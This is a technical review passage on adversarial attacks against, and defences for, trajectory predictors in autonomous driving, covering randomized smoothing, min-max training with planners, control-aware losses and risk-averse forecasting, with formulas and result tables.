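An attack that depends on an exact combination of positions should lose much of its effect, because the noise disturbs that combination. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, tested the method with 20 noisy copies against the attacks that require a possible future.

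The results depended heavily on the predictor and the data. On recordings from German roundabouts, an attack with shifts of up to 0.25 metres raised Trajectron++'s ADE from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. Adding noise to the car's controls during training and use lowered this to 0.49, but raised the error without an attack to 0.38. On the simulated left turns, the best smoothing tested for Trajectron++ lowered the error under an attack of the same size only from 0.66 to 0.64.

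Smoothing could also increase the error under attack. On the roundabouts, the error of a predictor trained without this noise rose from 4.99 to 10.60 metres when noise with a standard deviation equivalent to one metre was added to its controls.

The undefended predictors differed even more. ADAPT, from 2023, had a clean error of 0.54 metres on the roundabouts, more than four times that of Trajectron++, but its error rose to only 0.66 metres under the 0.25-metre attack. Someone choosing between the two by clean error would have picked Trajectron++, the more fragile one. The 0.25-metre attack also did far more damage here than similar attacks did on the simulated left turns, so an attack within realistic limits isn't always weak.

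Averaging can produce a path that the driver will not take. If half the noisy forecasts turn left and half turn right, their average goes straight. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by choosing a medoid, the forecast with the smallest total distance to the others in its group.

TrajRS also provides a mathematical guarantee. Let $p$ be the probability, over the random noise, that the forecast stays within a chosen distance $s$ of the true future. An adversary now shifts the history by $\delta$, which shifts the centre of the noise. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of an acceptable forecast after the shift is at least

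$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The worst case occurs when all the unacceptable forecasts lie on the side towards which the adversary moves the noise. The probability stays at or above one half as long as

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For instance, with $\sigma = 0.3$ metres and $p = 0.9$, this radius is 0.38 metres. In practice, the program estimates $p$ from random samples and uses a lower confidence bound on it.

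This guarantee holds against every attack within the radius, but the radius covers the whole history, not each position. The largest radius in one test was 0.73 metres, which allows shifts of 26 centimetres if all eight positions of one pedestrian move equally. The accepted error was an ADE of two metres, while ordinary predictors on the same data had errors of 0.2 to 0.3 metres. A pedestrian two metres from the forecast position may be in the road instead of on the pavement. The calculation also needs the true future, so it can certify a recorded scene but can't be used to check a moving car's current forecast.

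### When lower robust error is worth the clean error

A defence raises the error on ordinary histories by some amount $c$ and lowers it on attacked ones by $g$. If a share $q$ of histories are attacked, the defence lowers the average error overall when

$$q > \frac{c}{c + g}.$$

The table applies this to the results above. Its rows differ in data, attack and forecast length, so the errors are comparable only within the same setting.

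| Defence and test | Clean ADE, before and after | ADE under attack, before and after | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, AgentFormer, position limit of 0.5 m | 1.86, 2.52 | 5.09, 3.81 | 34% |
| RobustTraj, same test | 1.86, 1.91 | 5.09, 2.73 | 2% |
| Plain adversarial training, attack with physical limits | 1.86, 2.52 | 2.62, 2.86 | never |
| RobustTraj, attack with physical limits | 1.86, 1.91 | 2.62, 2.14 | 9% |
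| Jiao and colleagues, Argoverse 1 | 1.43, 1.75 | 5.17, 3.51 | 16% |
| Jiao and colleagues, Argoverse 2 | 0.79, 1.20 | 4.52, 2.67 | 18% |
| Smoothed controls, Trajectron++ on roundabouts, 0.25 m | 0.12, 0.38 | 4.99, 0.49 | 5% |

Hostile drivers following a computer-generated path surely make up a much smaller share of traffic than any of these. As protection against deliberate attacks, then, none of these defences would lower average error overall. They are worth using only if attacked errors are more dangerous than ordinary ones, or if training on perturbed histories also helps with natural surprises. Cao and colleagues make the second argument and describe the attack as a stand-in for unseen situations. Their tests contain only artificial perturbations, so they don't show how well the attack represents those situations. Hagenus and colleagues distinguish adversarial robustness from natural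 robustness, which concerns changes that ordinary driving could produce.

A detector could in principle avoid the loss of accuracy on unperturbed histories by applying a defence only to suspicious ones. Zhang and colleagues built a detector based on unusually variable acceleration. It caught 88% of attacks but also flagged 27% of normal paths. If one path in a thousand were an attack, it would raise about 300 false alarms for every attack it caught.

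Smoothing doesn't always increase clean error. Smoothing ADAPT's controls on the roundabout data lowered its clean error from 0.54 to 0.49 metres and its error under a one-metre attack from 0.75 to 0.57 metres. Schumann and colleagues suggest that smoothing can reduce overfitting, in which case it would harm clean accuracy less in a predictor that overfits.

### Stronger attacks and larger perturbations

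Measured robust error is a lower bound on the true worst case, so a weak search can greatly understate it. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the ADE of one learned driving model at a crossing was about 0.05 without an attack, 1.1 under an attack with a single gradient step and 3.2 under one with repeated steps. The attacked paths were often smooth but left the lane or overshot the turn, so a check for physically possible motion might not catch them.

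A fair test also lets the attacker adapt to the defence. Zhang and colleagues smoothed the histories and added random perturbations to the training data, and their attacker knew the smoothing method and included it in the gradient calculation. The combined defence reduced the error under attack by 26% but raised the error on clean data by 11%. Jiao and colleagues likewise assume an attacker with full knowledge of the predictor. Schumann and colleagues do not describe an attacker who accounts for the averaging in their tests of randomised smoothing, and such an attacker might do more damage.

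RobustTraj used two gradient steps per attack in training and 20 in testing, by which point further steps added little. But both attacks followed the same deterministic path through the predictor, which makes one result hard to interpret. When the perturbation limit doubled from 0.5 to 1 metre, the error after plain adversarial training rose from 3.81 to 6.81 metres, while the error after RobustTraj rose only from 2.73 to 2.86. The predictor may have learned to rely less on exact positions, or the gradient search may have stopped finding the worst perturbations. A search that uses only the predictor's outputs, like the one Zhang and colleagues ran, could help to tell these explanations apart.

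The small increase doesn't show that robustness extends beyond the perturbation size used in training, either. RobustTraj's clean errors differ between the two settings (1.91 and 1.95 metres), which suggests that Cao and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each. Jiao and colleagues changed the goal of the attack between training and testing but kept the limit at one metre. Neither paper reports how a predictor trained on shifts of up to half a metre performs when tested on shifts of up to one metre.

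*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) criticises much of the research for assuming that attackers know the predictor's parameters, although most real systems keep them private. When testing a defence, however, it is safer to assume that the attacker knows the parameters. Keeping them private may not offer much protection anyway, since about 90% of the paths that Zhang and colleagues computed for one predictor also raised the error of another.

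### From lower error to safer plans

The same forecast error can be harmless for one planner and dangerous for another. AdvDO tested how its attack affected two planners in 150 nuScenes scenes, with all other cars following their recorded paths. When the planners followed a single six-second plan to the end, the one that kept to the centre of the lane collided in 26 scenes. The other, an MPC planner that could leave its lane, collided in 10 scenes and drove off the road in 43. Replanning every half second, with no change to the predictor, reduced the collisions to 12 and 7, and the MPC planner's off-road cases to 23.

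Weighting each forecast error by its effect on the planner also made the attack look weaker. AgentFormer's ordinary ADE rose by 85%, but the weighted version rose by only 49%. This is a reason to let the adversary target the cost of control rather than forecast error.

Cao and colleagues also connected RobustTraj to an MPC planner. Their attack led to collisions in 10 cases with the ordinary AgentFormer and in none with RobustTraj. This is the most direct evidence that training on perturbed histories can prevent crashes, but the test is very small. Even in cases like these, the true collision rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The researchers don't say how many scenes they attacked in total. If they picked the 10 cases because the ordinary predictor crashed in them, RobustTraj could not have done worse on them, and any new crashes it caused in other scenes would not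 show up in the test. The other cars also replayed their recorded motion and couldn't react.

In the hard-braking example from Zhang and colleagues, their defence reduced the forecast's average sideways error from 1.27 to 0.91 metres. The planner still braked for a lane change the other car never made, but at 6 m/s² instead of 12.

Schumann and colleagues' 2025 study includes an attack for which ADE is almost useless as a safety measure. The attack is designed to steer the other car's future path into the ego vehicle while keeping the forecast close to what it would have been without the attack. When it altered the car's controls, 72% of the paths led to a collision, but the ADE stayed between 0.11 and 0.12 metres, about the same as on unaltered data. The error stayed low because Schumann and colleagues measured it against the original future path, not the one that ended in a collision.

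The largest shift in these histories averaged only five to seven centimetres. A predictor given almost the same history will produce almost the same forecast, and making it less sensitive to small changes can't help. The danger comes from what the driver does in the next 1.2 seconds, so the planner has to leave room for a turn that is unlikely under the forecast.

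## Tests on unfamiliar driving: a predictor trained against rising control cost

Agarwal and colleagues trained a predictor against an adversary designed to raise the cost of the robot's own motion, not just the forecast error in metres. They also tested it on unfamiliar driving, using lane changes that human drivers made at over 35 m/s (126 km/h). By contrast, RobustTraj and similar defences were tested only on computer-generated perturbations.

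### What the forecaster and the adversary compete over

The predictor, which Agarwal and colleagues call the forecaster, has parameters $\theta$. The adversary has parameters $\phi$ and adds a perturbation $\delta_\phi$ to the history $X$, so the forecast is $\hat Y = M_\theta(X + \delta_\phi)$. The planner then finds the controls $u(\hat Y)$ that would be cheapest if the forecast were correct. With $C(u, Y)$ as the cost of controls $u$ when the true future is $Y$, the game is

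$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; J(\theta, \phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, C\big(u(\hat Y), Y\big) - C\big(u(Y), Y\big) + \lambda_f \lVert \hat Y - Y \rVert^2 - \lambda_a \lVert \delta_\phi \rVert^2 \Big].$$

The first two terms together are the extra control cost, which compares the planner's actual choice with the one it would have made had it known the future. This difference is zero if the forecast leads to the same controls as the truth, however wrong the forecast is in metres. Neither player can affect $C(u(Y), Y)$, so subtracting it doesn't change the training, but it makes percentage improvements look larger. If a drive would cost 100 with perfect foresight, cutting the extra cost from 10 to 7 reduces it by 30% but lowers the total by less than 3%.

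The term with $\lambda_f$ penalises ordinary forecast error, which keeps the forecast close to the truth even where errors would not affect the control cost. The last term penalises large changes to the history. If this penalty is squared and the adversary can perturb each history separately, the result is the Lagrangian form of distributionally robust optimisation. The recorded future stays fixed, as in most training on altered histories.

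Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the two weights. The straight-line predictor from the theory section suggests why. Suppose its forecast is already off by one metre and $\lambda_a = 60$. If each squared metre of error adds 1 to the objective, through the control cost and $\lambda_f$ together, the adversary's best perturbation is 0.64 metres. If it adds 1.2, the best perturbation is 7 metres, and above about 1.22 the adversary can increase the objective without limit. An engineer who raises $\lambda_f$ to put more weight on forecast accuracy may therefore have to raise $\lambda_a$ too.

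### How gradients pass through the planner

Training both players requires computing how a small change in the forecast would change the control cost. This is difficult because the planner's output is the solution of an optimisation problem. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (2018) differentiates only at the solution, because recording every iteration of the solver and differentiating through all of them takes memory and time that grow with the number of iterations.

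If no limit on the controls is active, the planning cost has zero slope at the best controls, so $\nabla_u C(u, \hat Y) = 0$. When the forecast changes slightly, the controls must change so that the slope remains zero. The implicit function theorem, which *Learning Model Predictive Controllers with Real-Time Attention for Real-World Navigation* (2022) also uses for this purpose, turns this requirement into a formula:

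$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial \hat Y} = -\big(\nabla^2_{uu} C\big)^{-1}\, \nabla^2_{u\hat Y} C .$$

Multiplying this derivative by the slope of the true cost with respect to the controls gives the effect of the forecast on the cost. Ordinary backpropagation then carries the result into the predictor and the adversary. Agarwal and colleagues used CVXPYLAYERS, a library that computes such derivatives for convex optimisation problems, including constrained ones.

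A two-step example shows what this adds to forecast error. A robot starts at position 0 and follows a moving target along a line. Its cost is the squared distance from the target after each step, plus the squared length of each move. If the forecasts of the target's two positions are off by $e_1$ and $e_2$ metres, working through the algebra gives an extra control cost of

$$\frac{2e_1^2 + 2e_1 e_2 + 3e_2^2}{5}.$$

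Two forecasts that are each a metre too far to the right raise the control cost by 1.4. If the first is a metre too far right and the second a metre too far left, the control cost rises by only 0.6, because the robot avoids large moves and so only partly follows a target that seems to jump back and forth. The average displacement error is one metre in both cases. An adversary that targets control cost will therefore tend to produce errors that persist in one direction.

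The gradient can also vanish. If the car is already braking as hard as it can, a slightly worse forecast doesn't change the controls, so the control term gives neither player a training signal.

### What counts as a solution

Agarwal and colleagues update the two players alternately, one raising $J$ and the other lowering it. In a global Nash equilibrium $(\theta^*, \phi^*)$, neither player could do better by changing its own parameters alone:

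$$J(\theta^*, \phi) \;\le\; J(\theta^*, \phi^*) \;\le\; J(\theta, \phi^*) \quad \text{for all } \theta \text{ and } \phi.$$

With neural networks, such a point may not exist, and no practical method reliably finds it. A more modest goal is a local Nash equilibrium, where the inequalities only have to hold for parameters near $\theta^*$ and $\phi^*$.

At a local equilibrium of a smooth game, both gradients are zero. The matrix of second derivatives of $J$ in $\theta$ is positive semidefinite, so $J$ doesn't curve downwards in any of the forecaster's directions. The corresponding matrix for the adversary's parameters is negative semidefinite. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a local Nash equilibrium, although Agarwal and colleagues call them sufficient.

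Suppose the cost is $J = x^3$, where the forecaster chooses $x$ and the adversary has no influence. At $x = 0$ the first and second derivatives are both zero, so all the conditions hold. Yet moving to $x = -0.1$ lowers the cost to $-0.001$, and any smaller step in that direction also lowers it.

The conditions become sufficient if $J$ curves strictly upwards in every direction for the forecaster and strictly downwards in every direction for the adversary. Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019) call such a point a differential Nash equilibrium in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*. Many neural networks cannot meet this condition exactly. In a network of rectified linear units, doubling the weights that enter a unit and halving those that leave it doesn't change any forecast, so $J$ is flat in that direction.

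### Why the two players can circle

Even when an equilibrium exists, gradient steps may not reach it. The simplest example is $J = xy$, where the forecaster chooses $x$ to lower $J$ and the adversary chooses $y$ to raise it. The only equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$. If both players move at the same time with step size $\eta$, then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t,$$

and squaring and adding gives

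$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + \eta^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

The players spiral outwards, and at $\eta = 0.1$ their distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of about 1.6 in 100 steps. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes that simultaneous steps diverge in games of this type at any step size.

If the adversary instead responds to the forecaster's new position, so that $y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_{t+1}$, then $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$ never changes. The players therefore stay on an ellipse around the equilibrium and don't converge to it. At $\eta = 0.1$, one circuit takes about 63 steps. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) shows that alternating play in such games follows a conic section. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018)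 proves that the average of all the players' positions converges. That is less useful for a neural network, because averaging its weights doesn't average its forecasts.

Alternating updates therefore prevent the worst behaviour in this game but don't solve it. Curvature can. If the game is

$$J = xy + \frac{\mu}{2}\,(x^2 - y^2)$$

with $\mu = 0.1$, even simultaneous steps of 0.1 spiral inwards, and the distance to the equilibrium falls by 39% in 100 steps. The penalties on forecast error and perturbation size can supply some curvature of this kind, which is another way in which the two weights may affect training. Agarwal and colleagues report that their method converges slowly.

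### What second-order methods guarantee

Plain gradient steps can also settle at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. Near a stationary point, the players' movement depends on the curvature of $J$ in each player's own parameters and on a rotation caused by each player reacting to the other. Mazumdar and colleagues show that this rotation can hold the players at a point where one of them could do better by moving alone.

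Mazumdar and colleagues' method, local symplectic surgery, uses second derivatives to cancel the rotation near stationary points. In one two-variable game, gradient steps could converge to any of four points, depending on where they started, and one of those points was not an equilibrium. Local symplectic surgery converged only to the other three. In general, the method's only attracting stationary points are differential Nash equilibria. But Mazumdar and colleagues assume that such equilibria exist, and the method may still cycle or diverge.

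*Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2024), by Gupta, Liu and colleagues including Fridovich-Keil, later addressed the same problem. It proves that if its algorithm converges, it reaches a strict local Nash equilibrium, and that close to that point the remaining distance shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per step. The proof requires $J$ to have three continuous derivatives and its second-derivative matrices to be invertible at stationary points. Rectified linear units violate the first condition, and the flat directions described above violate the second.

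Agarwal and colleagues cite the 2019 method but trained with Adam, a standard optimiser that scales each parameter's step using its recent gradients. Adam needs only first derivatives, so each step takes less computation, but it is not guaranteed to reach a local Nash equilibrium in such a game.

A Nash equilibrium may not even be the right target for robust training. Consider

$$J = -x^2 + 4xy - 2y^2.$$

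For any $x$, the adversary's best reply is $y = x$, which gives a cost of $x^2$. The forecaster's worst-case cost is therefore lowest at $x = 0$, and gradient steps of 0.1 converge there. This point isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the forecaster could lower $J$ by moving if the adversary stayed at $y = 0$, so a method that accepts only Nash equilibria would reject it. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of play. A Nash equilibrium assumes that both sides choose at once, whereas in a min-max problem the adversary replies to the forecaster. Training a predictor to withstand the worst perturbation is a min-max problem, so the missing Nash guarantee matters less than whether the adversary found strong perturbations.

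### Results on unfamiliar series and fast lane changes

In the first experiment, Agarwal and colleagues used 4,000 synthetic time series for training and 1,000 for testing. On unfamiliar series, the overall cost $J$ was 50.81% lower with their method than with a predictor trained on randomly perturbed histories. The second experiment used lane changes made by 19 people in a driving simulator, with 500 for training and 100 for testing. For lane changes above 35 m/s, the overall cost was 30.14% lower with their method than with a predictor trained with random noise.

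Random noise also gives the predictor more varied histories, so the gains over noise training suggest that the choice of perturbations matters. On familiar data, however, the game-trained predictor did slightly worse than the noise-trained one, so its value depends on how often unfamiliar driving occurs.

The lane-change result is the better evidence for natural robustness, but the test is narrow. The predictor forecast the ego vehicle's own path, which the planner then followed. A lower cost meant closer or smoother tracking, and the experiment could not show whether a car would avoid a pedestrian or another vehicle. The 30.14% reduction is in overall cost, which includes forecast error as well as driving cost.

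Speed is also only one way in which driving can be unfamiliar, and the test includes nothing like a pedestrian who turns back halfway across the road. A lane change covers more road at 40 m/s than at 30 m/s, but its shape may be much the same, so a predictor that rescaled each history by the car's speed might have achieved a similar gain without an adversary.

The two-layer networks were far smaller than predictors such as AgentFormer, and larger networks could make the game harder to train. The sensitivity to $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_a$ is also a practical problem, because an engineer would need unfamiliar driving data to choose them well, and such data are scarce by definition.

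Earlier that year, two members of the team had tested a related idea in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (Agarwal and Chinchali, 2022), which altered the camera images a robot uses to plan its path. Their adversary changed a compressed description of each image to increase the planner's cost, with a penalty for moving far from the original description. They then retrained the robot's vision and planning networks on both the original and altered images. On unfamiliar tests, control performance was up to 36.2% better than after training with standard image changes such as random crops.

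This procedure attacks only the original networks, so it can't cycle, but the retrained networks may have new weaknesses that the procedure doesn't test for. If an altered scene requires a different path, which would make the old label wrong, an offline planner can compute a new one, whereas the forecasting game has no way to correct the label.

### Control-aware losses without an adversary

A predictor can learn which errors matter to the planner without adversarial training. Ivanovic and Pavone, who compared the two head-on forecasts described earlier, obtained their sensitivities by learning a planning cost from recorded human driving. They proposed using these sensitivities to evaluate predictors, but the sensitivities can also serve as weights in a training loss.

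McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, trained predictors with such weights. Their most successful method starts from a recorded scene and replaces one pedestrian's path with alternatives sampled from the predictor. For each alternative $k$, the planner computes new controls $\hat u_n^k$, and the weight for pedestrian $n$ is the largest resulting change:

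$$w_n = \max_k \lVert u - \hat u_n^k \rVert_1, \qquad \max_\theta \sum_n w_n \log q_\theta(y_n \mid x).$$

Here $u$ is the planner's output when everyone follows their recorded path, and $q_\theta(y_n \mid x)$ is the probability the predictor assigns to the recorded path. A pedestrian behind the car gets almost no weight, because no path they might take would change the car's controls. A pedestrian who might step out in front of the car gets a large weight, even if they waited in the recording. The method only needs to run the planner, so it works with planners that have no usable gradient.

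McAllister and colleagues tested the predictors in CARLA, an open driving simulator, where a car drove 200 metres past pedestrians who sometimes crossed. They had pedestrians cross more often in testing than in training, so this also tested the predictors on unfamiliar data.

| Training loss | Collisions in 100 drives | ADE | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recorded paths | 11 | 2.09 m | 9.97 m/s |
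| Error in the resulting controls only | 14 | 3.48 m | 10.45 m/s |
| Likelihood, weighted by the planner's gradient at the forecast | 4 | 1.98 m | 9.53 m/s |
| Likelihood, weighted by the largest change in controls | 1 | 2.14 m | 9.46 m/s |
| None (samples from the simulator's true distribution) | 2 | 1.58 m | 10.54 m/s |

If the two losses were equally safe, a gap as large as 11 collisions to 1 would arise by chance in only about one in 200 comparisons. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because McAllister and colleagues tried several losses and this one did best. The difference between 1 and 4 collisions could easily be chance. The predictor with 1 collision had a slightly higher ADE than the ordinary one, so ranking them by ADE would have favoured the one that crashed more.

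Training on control error alone gave the most collisions and the highest ADE, which supports Agarwal and colleagues' decision to keep a forecast-error term in their objective. But the weighted losses show that a predictor can benefit from the planner's cost without solving a min-max problem. No experiment described here compares weighted losses with min-max training on the same task, so it is unclear how much the adversary contributes.

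A weighted loss can only make some recorded paths count more, like the reweighting adversaries in the theory section. The forecasting game also adds altered histories.

In *ManiCast*, Kedia, Dan and colleagues (2023) used similar weights to train forecasts for a robot arm working beside a person. They wanted forecasts that give every robot plan the same cost as the person's true movement would. Training on this goal directly is difficult because collision checks have no useful gradient and engineers often adjust the cost function later. The team instead drew half the training examples from moments when the person's movement could raise the robot's cost, such as when a hand reached towards a pot the robot was stirring.

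In ten replayed handovers with a real arm, the robot recognised the handover point 0.45 seconds earlier than if it had relied on the person's current pose. With ordinary fine-tuning, the gain was 0.19 seconds. When the robot had to stop stirring, the gains were 0.25 and 0.20 seconds, a difference within measurement error.

### Learning from forecasts that caused trouble

Engineers can also find important errors after a robot has driven. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, score each drive by its regret, which measures how much better the robot could have acted if it had known what the people around it would do. They first convert the value of each possible action into a probability, with better actions more probable, and then calculate

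$$\text{regret} = \max_a P(a \mid \text{what people did}) - P(\hat a \mid \text{what people did}),$$

where $\hat a$ is the action the robot took. The conversion makes different scenes comparable. In one example, a car expected a stopped truck to move off and crashed. In another, a car swerved sharply at a junction. The raw loss of value was about the same (11.4 and 11.7), but the probability version gave the crash a regret of 0.56 and the swerve 0.34.

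Nakamura and colleagues trained AgentFormer on nuScenes and then ran it with a planner in 96 simulated scenes, where its ADE rose from 0.37 to more than 0.6 metres. They fine-tuned it on different selections of these scenes and tested it on three held-out scenes with high regret.

| Scenes used for fine-tuning | Collision cost in held-out high-regret scenes |
|---|---|
| None | 10.8 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 |
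| 20 chosen at random | 7.2 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 |
| All 76 available | 1.2 |

Choosing the right 20 scenes cut the collision cost by 65%, but using all the data worked better. Choosing scenes by regret is therefore mainly useful when training on everything would take too long. Three test scenes are too few to estimate the effect's size elsewhere.

The ADE in these scenes was almost the same after training on the 20 high-regret scenes (0.333 metres) as after training on all 76 (0.326 metres), even though the average collision cost was three times as high. Unlike adversarial training, this method trains on events that actually happened to the robot. However, the robot must first make the mistake, so the initial drives should take place in simulation or under close supervision.

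### Later games and closed-loop training

*A Game-Theoretic Framework for Joint Forecasting and Planning* (2023) reverses the roles by making the forecaster the adversary. The forecaster generates futures that are bad for the planner, while the planner learns to stay safe. A limit on the KL divergence from the recorded behaviour keeps the forecasts plausible but, as usual with such limits, also rules out any behaviour that has zero probability in the recorded distribution.

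Training could reach an approximate equilibrium if each side were free to choose any probability distribution over paths. The expected cost would then be linear in each side's choice, and both sides could use updates whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed choice. The practical algorithm instead adjusts neural network weights. The cost isn't linear in those weights, so this argument doesn't guarantee that training will converge.

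A broader test of natural robustness is to run a predictor on a data set it wasn't trained on. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) trained predictors on four data sets of recorded traffic and tested them with two planners on a fifth, nuPlan. They chose scenes in which the ego vehicle and another road user were likely to reach the same point at about the same time. More accurate forecasts did not always lead to better driving, and in some cases networks with up to 86% fewer parameters led to driving that was as good or better.

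Bouzidi and colleagues also found that agreement between successive forecasts helps. A predictor that alternates between "turning" and "going straight" can make the planner hesitate, and tests that score a single forecast per scene can't detect this. The objective used by Agarwal and colleagues doesn't reward such consistency either. The other vehicles in these nuPlan tests followed their recorded paths, so they didn't react to the ego vehicle.

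The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) calls for metrics that penalise hazardous errors more heavily than harmless ones. It also recommends forecasts that depend on the ego vehicle's plan, but the forecasting game doesn't provide such forecasts.

*Rectify, Don't Regret* (Yadav, Bohn and Meisen, 2026) exposes a predictor to its own mistakes during training, without an adversary. The predictor forecasts the ego vehicle's path, as in the lane-change experiment. The car follows this forecast briefly and ends up slightly off course, and the predictor must forecast again from there. Compared with ordinary training, this reduced collisions by up to 35% and off-road driving by up to 67% across three data sets.

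Yadav and colleagues also found that when gradients flowed back through the whole simulated drive, the model became dependent on how often it replanned during training and did worse at other rates. Blocking those gradients forced it to correct its drift starting from wherever it was. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) combines similar simulated drives with recordings and explains that the simulated drives must be long enough for errors to build up, but short enough to leave part of the recorded future to learn from.

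In *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026) trained a network to directly assign a cost to each path the ego vehicle could physically follow, so that engineers can still adjust safety requirements after training. Without fine-tuning, their planner had a lower collision rate than two existing systems, SparseDrive and Alpamayo, on recorded drives from outside its training data.

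Differentiating through a planner has also become more practical since 2022. *TurboMPC* (2026) runs the whole calculation on a graphics processor. In one test, a neural network learned the cost weights for a controller that steers a point through three-dimensional space. The controller planned eight steps ahead, and training took 31 minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

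## Simulation with a planner: pessimistic forecasts compared with worst-case and risk-averse planning

Another way to protect a planner is to give it forecasts that deliberately overstate the danger. In RAP, Nishimura and colleagues train a predictor to produce such forecasts. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (Zhao and Soatto, 2025) leaves the trained predictor unchanged and pushes some of its forecasts towards a collision while the car is driving. In both methods the planner still minimises expected cost, and both studies compare it in simulation with planners that receive ordinary forecasts and handle the risk themselves.

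### Training a predictor to exaggerate danger

RAP starts from an ordinary trained predictor that, like AgentFormer, uses a random code $Z$. An encoder gives the code's normal distribution $p$, and a decoder $g$ turns the history $X$ and the code into a forecast. Nishimura and colleagues keep the decoder fixed and learn another distribution $q$ over the codes that makes high-cost futures more likely.

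For a plan $\pi$ with cost $J^\pi$, the new distribution has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{Z \sim q}\big[J^\pi(g(X,Z))\big] = \text{CVaR}_\beta^{\,Z \sim p}\big[J^\pi(g(X,Z))\big].$$

The left side is the average cost under the pessimistic forecasts, which any ordinary planner can compute. If it equals the CVaR for every plan, minimising average cost with the pessimistic forecasts is the same as minimising CVaR with the original ones.

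Many predictors satisfy this constraint, even one that always forecasts the same path, provided that path's cost equals the CVaR. Nishimura and colleagues therefore look for the $q$ with the smallest KL divergence from $p$, which keeps the forecasts as close to the originals as the constraint allows.

A new encoder produces $q$ from the history, the desired risk level and the car's planned motion. To train it, the program repeats three steps:

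1. Draw many forecasts from the original predictor and estimate the CVaR of their costs, $r$.
2. Draw forecasts using the new encoder and average their costs to get $\hat r$.
3. Adjust the new encoder to reduce $a\,\rho(\hat r - r) + b\,\text{KL}(q, p)$.

The weight $a$ grows during training, so the constraint gradually tightens. Each training example also gets a random risk level, so a user can choose the level later without retraining.

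The function $\rho$ is asymmetric. For an error $e = \hat r - r$ and a scale $s$,

$$\rho(e) = \begin{cases} s|e| & \text{if } se \le 1, \\ \log(se) & \text{if } se > 1. \end{cases}$$

Underestimating the risk by $10/s$ costs 10, while overestimating it by the same amount costs only 2.3, so the encoder tends to err on the side of caution. (The printed formula drops from 1 to 0 at $se = 1$, so the second line probably lacks a "1 +".)

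### Outside the ambiguity set, with the same expected cost

RAP's forecasts don't have to belong to CVaR's ambiguity set. Nishimura and colleagues say membership is hard to verify because the set depends on the risk measure and the risk level. They argue the planner is protected anyway, since any $q$ that satisfies the constraint gives the same expected cost as the worst distribution in the set.

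The earlier scene with a pedestrian who waits, walks or runs shows that the solution can fall outside. If the car keeps its speed, the CVaR over the worst 10% is 28. At a $\tau$ of about 34, the adversary with a KL penalty would choose the distribution closest to the forecast in KL divergence among all those with an expected cost of 28.

| Distribution | Waits | Walks | Runs | Expected cost of keeping speed |
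|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 90% | 8% | 2% | 2.8 |
| Worst distribution in CVaR's ambiguity set | 0% | 80% | 20% | 28 |
| Closest to the forecast in KL divergence | 65% | 8% | 27% | 28 |

In the last row, running is almost 14 times as likely as in the forecast, which exceeds CVaR's tenfold cap. The pedestrian still has a 65% chance of waiting, whereas the worst distribution under CVaR gives waiting zero probability. RAP can only approximate this solution, because its encoder is limited to normal distributions over the codes.

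A pessimistic forecast is also correct only for the plan it was made for. With the probabilities in the last row, braking has an expected cost of 9.1, but its CVaR is 8. The new encoder therefore needs the car's planned motion as an input. In the planning experiments, however, the planner drew its forecasts for an initial trajectory and then used them to search for a better one, so the expected cost may not equal the CVaR for the final plan.

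### Pedestrians who walk more slowly than in training

Nishimura and colleagues tested RAP in a simple simulation of a car on a straight road and a pedestrian who crosses either slowly or quickly. In one scene, the car would hit a slow pedestrian but pass safely behind a fast one. The original predictor forecast both speeds about equally often, while RAP, set to the worst 5%, mostly forecast the slow speed.

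The planner started from a constant speed of 14 m/s. It tried 100 random variations, averaged the best 30 and repeated this ten times. Its objective combined a penalty for leaving the target speed with a time-to-collision cost, which at each moment is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\lambda_t} - \frac{d^2}{2\lambda_d}\right).$$

Here $t$ is the time until the car and pedestrian are closest if both keep their current velocity, $d$ is their distance at that time, and $\lambda_t$ and $\lambda_d$ set the scales. The cost is near 1 just before a collision and near 0 when there is no danger.

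A planner that estimates CVaR from ordinary forecasts needs many of them. With a single forecast, the estimate is the cost of that forecast. With 16 forecasts, there is a 44% chance that none come from the worst 5%, and with 64 the chance is about 4%. In the simulation, the planner that handled risk itself did clearly worse with fewer than 16 forecasts, because it underestimated the danger and stayed too close to its target speed. RAP's results hardly depended on the number of forecasts.

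Nishimura and colleagues then reduced the pedestrians' average speed by 25% without retraining the predictor. The table gives averages over 500 episodes.

| Where the risk is handled | Forecasts | Pedestrians | Time-to-collision cost |
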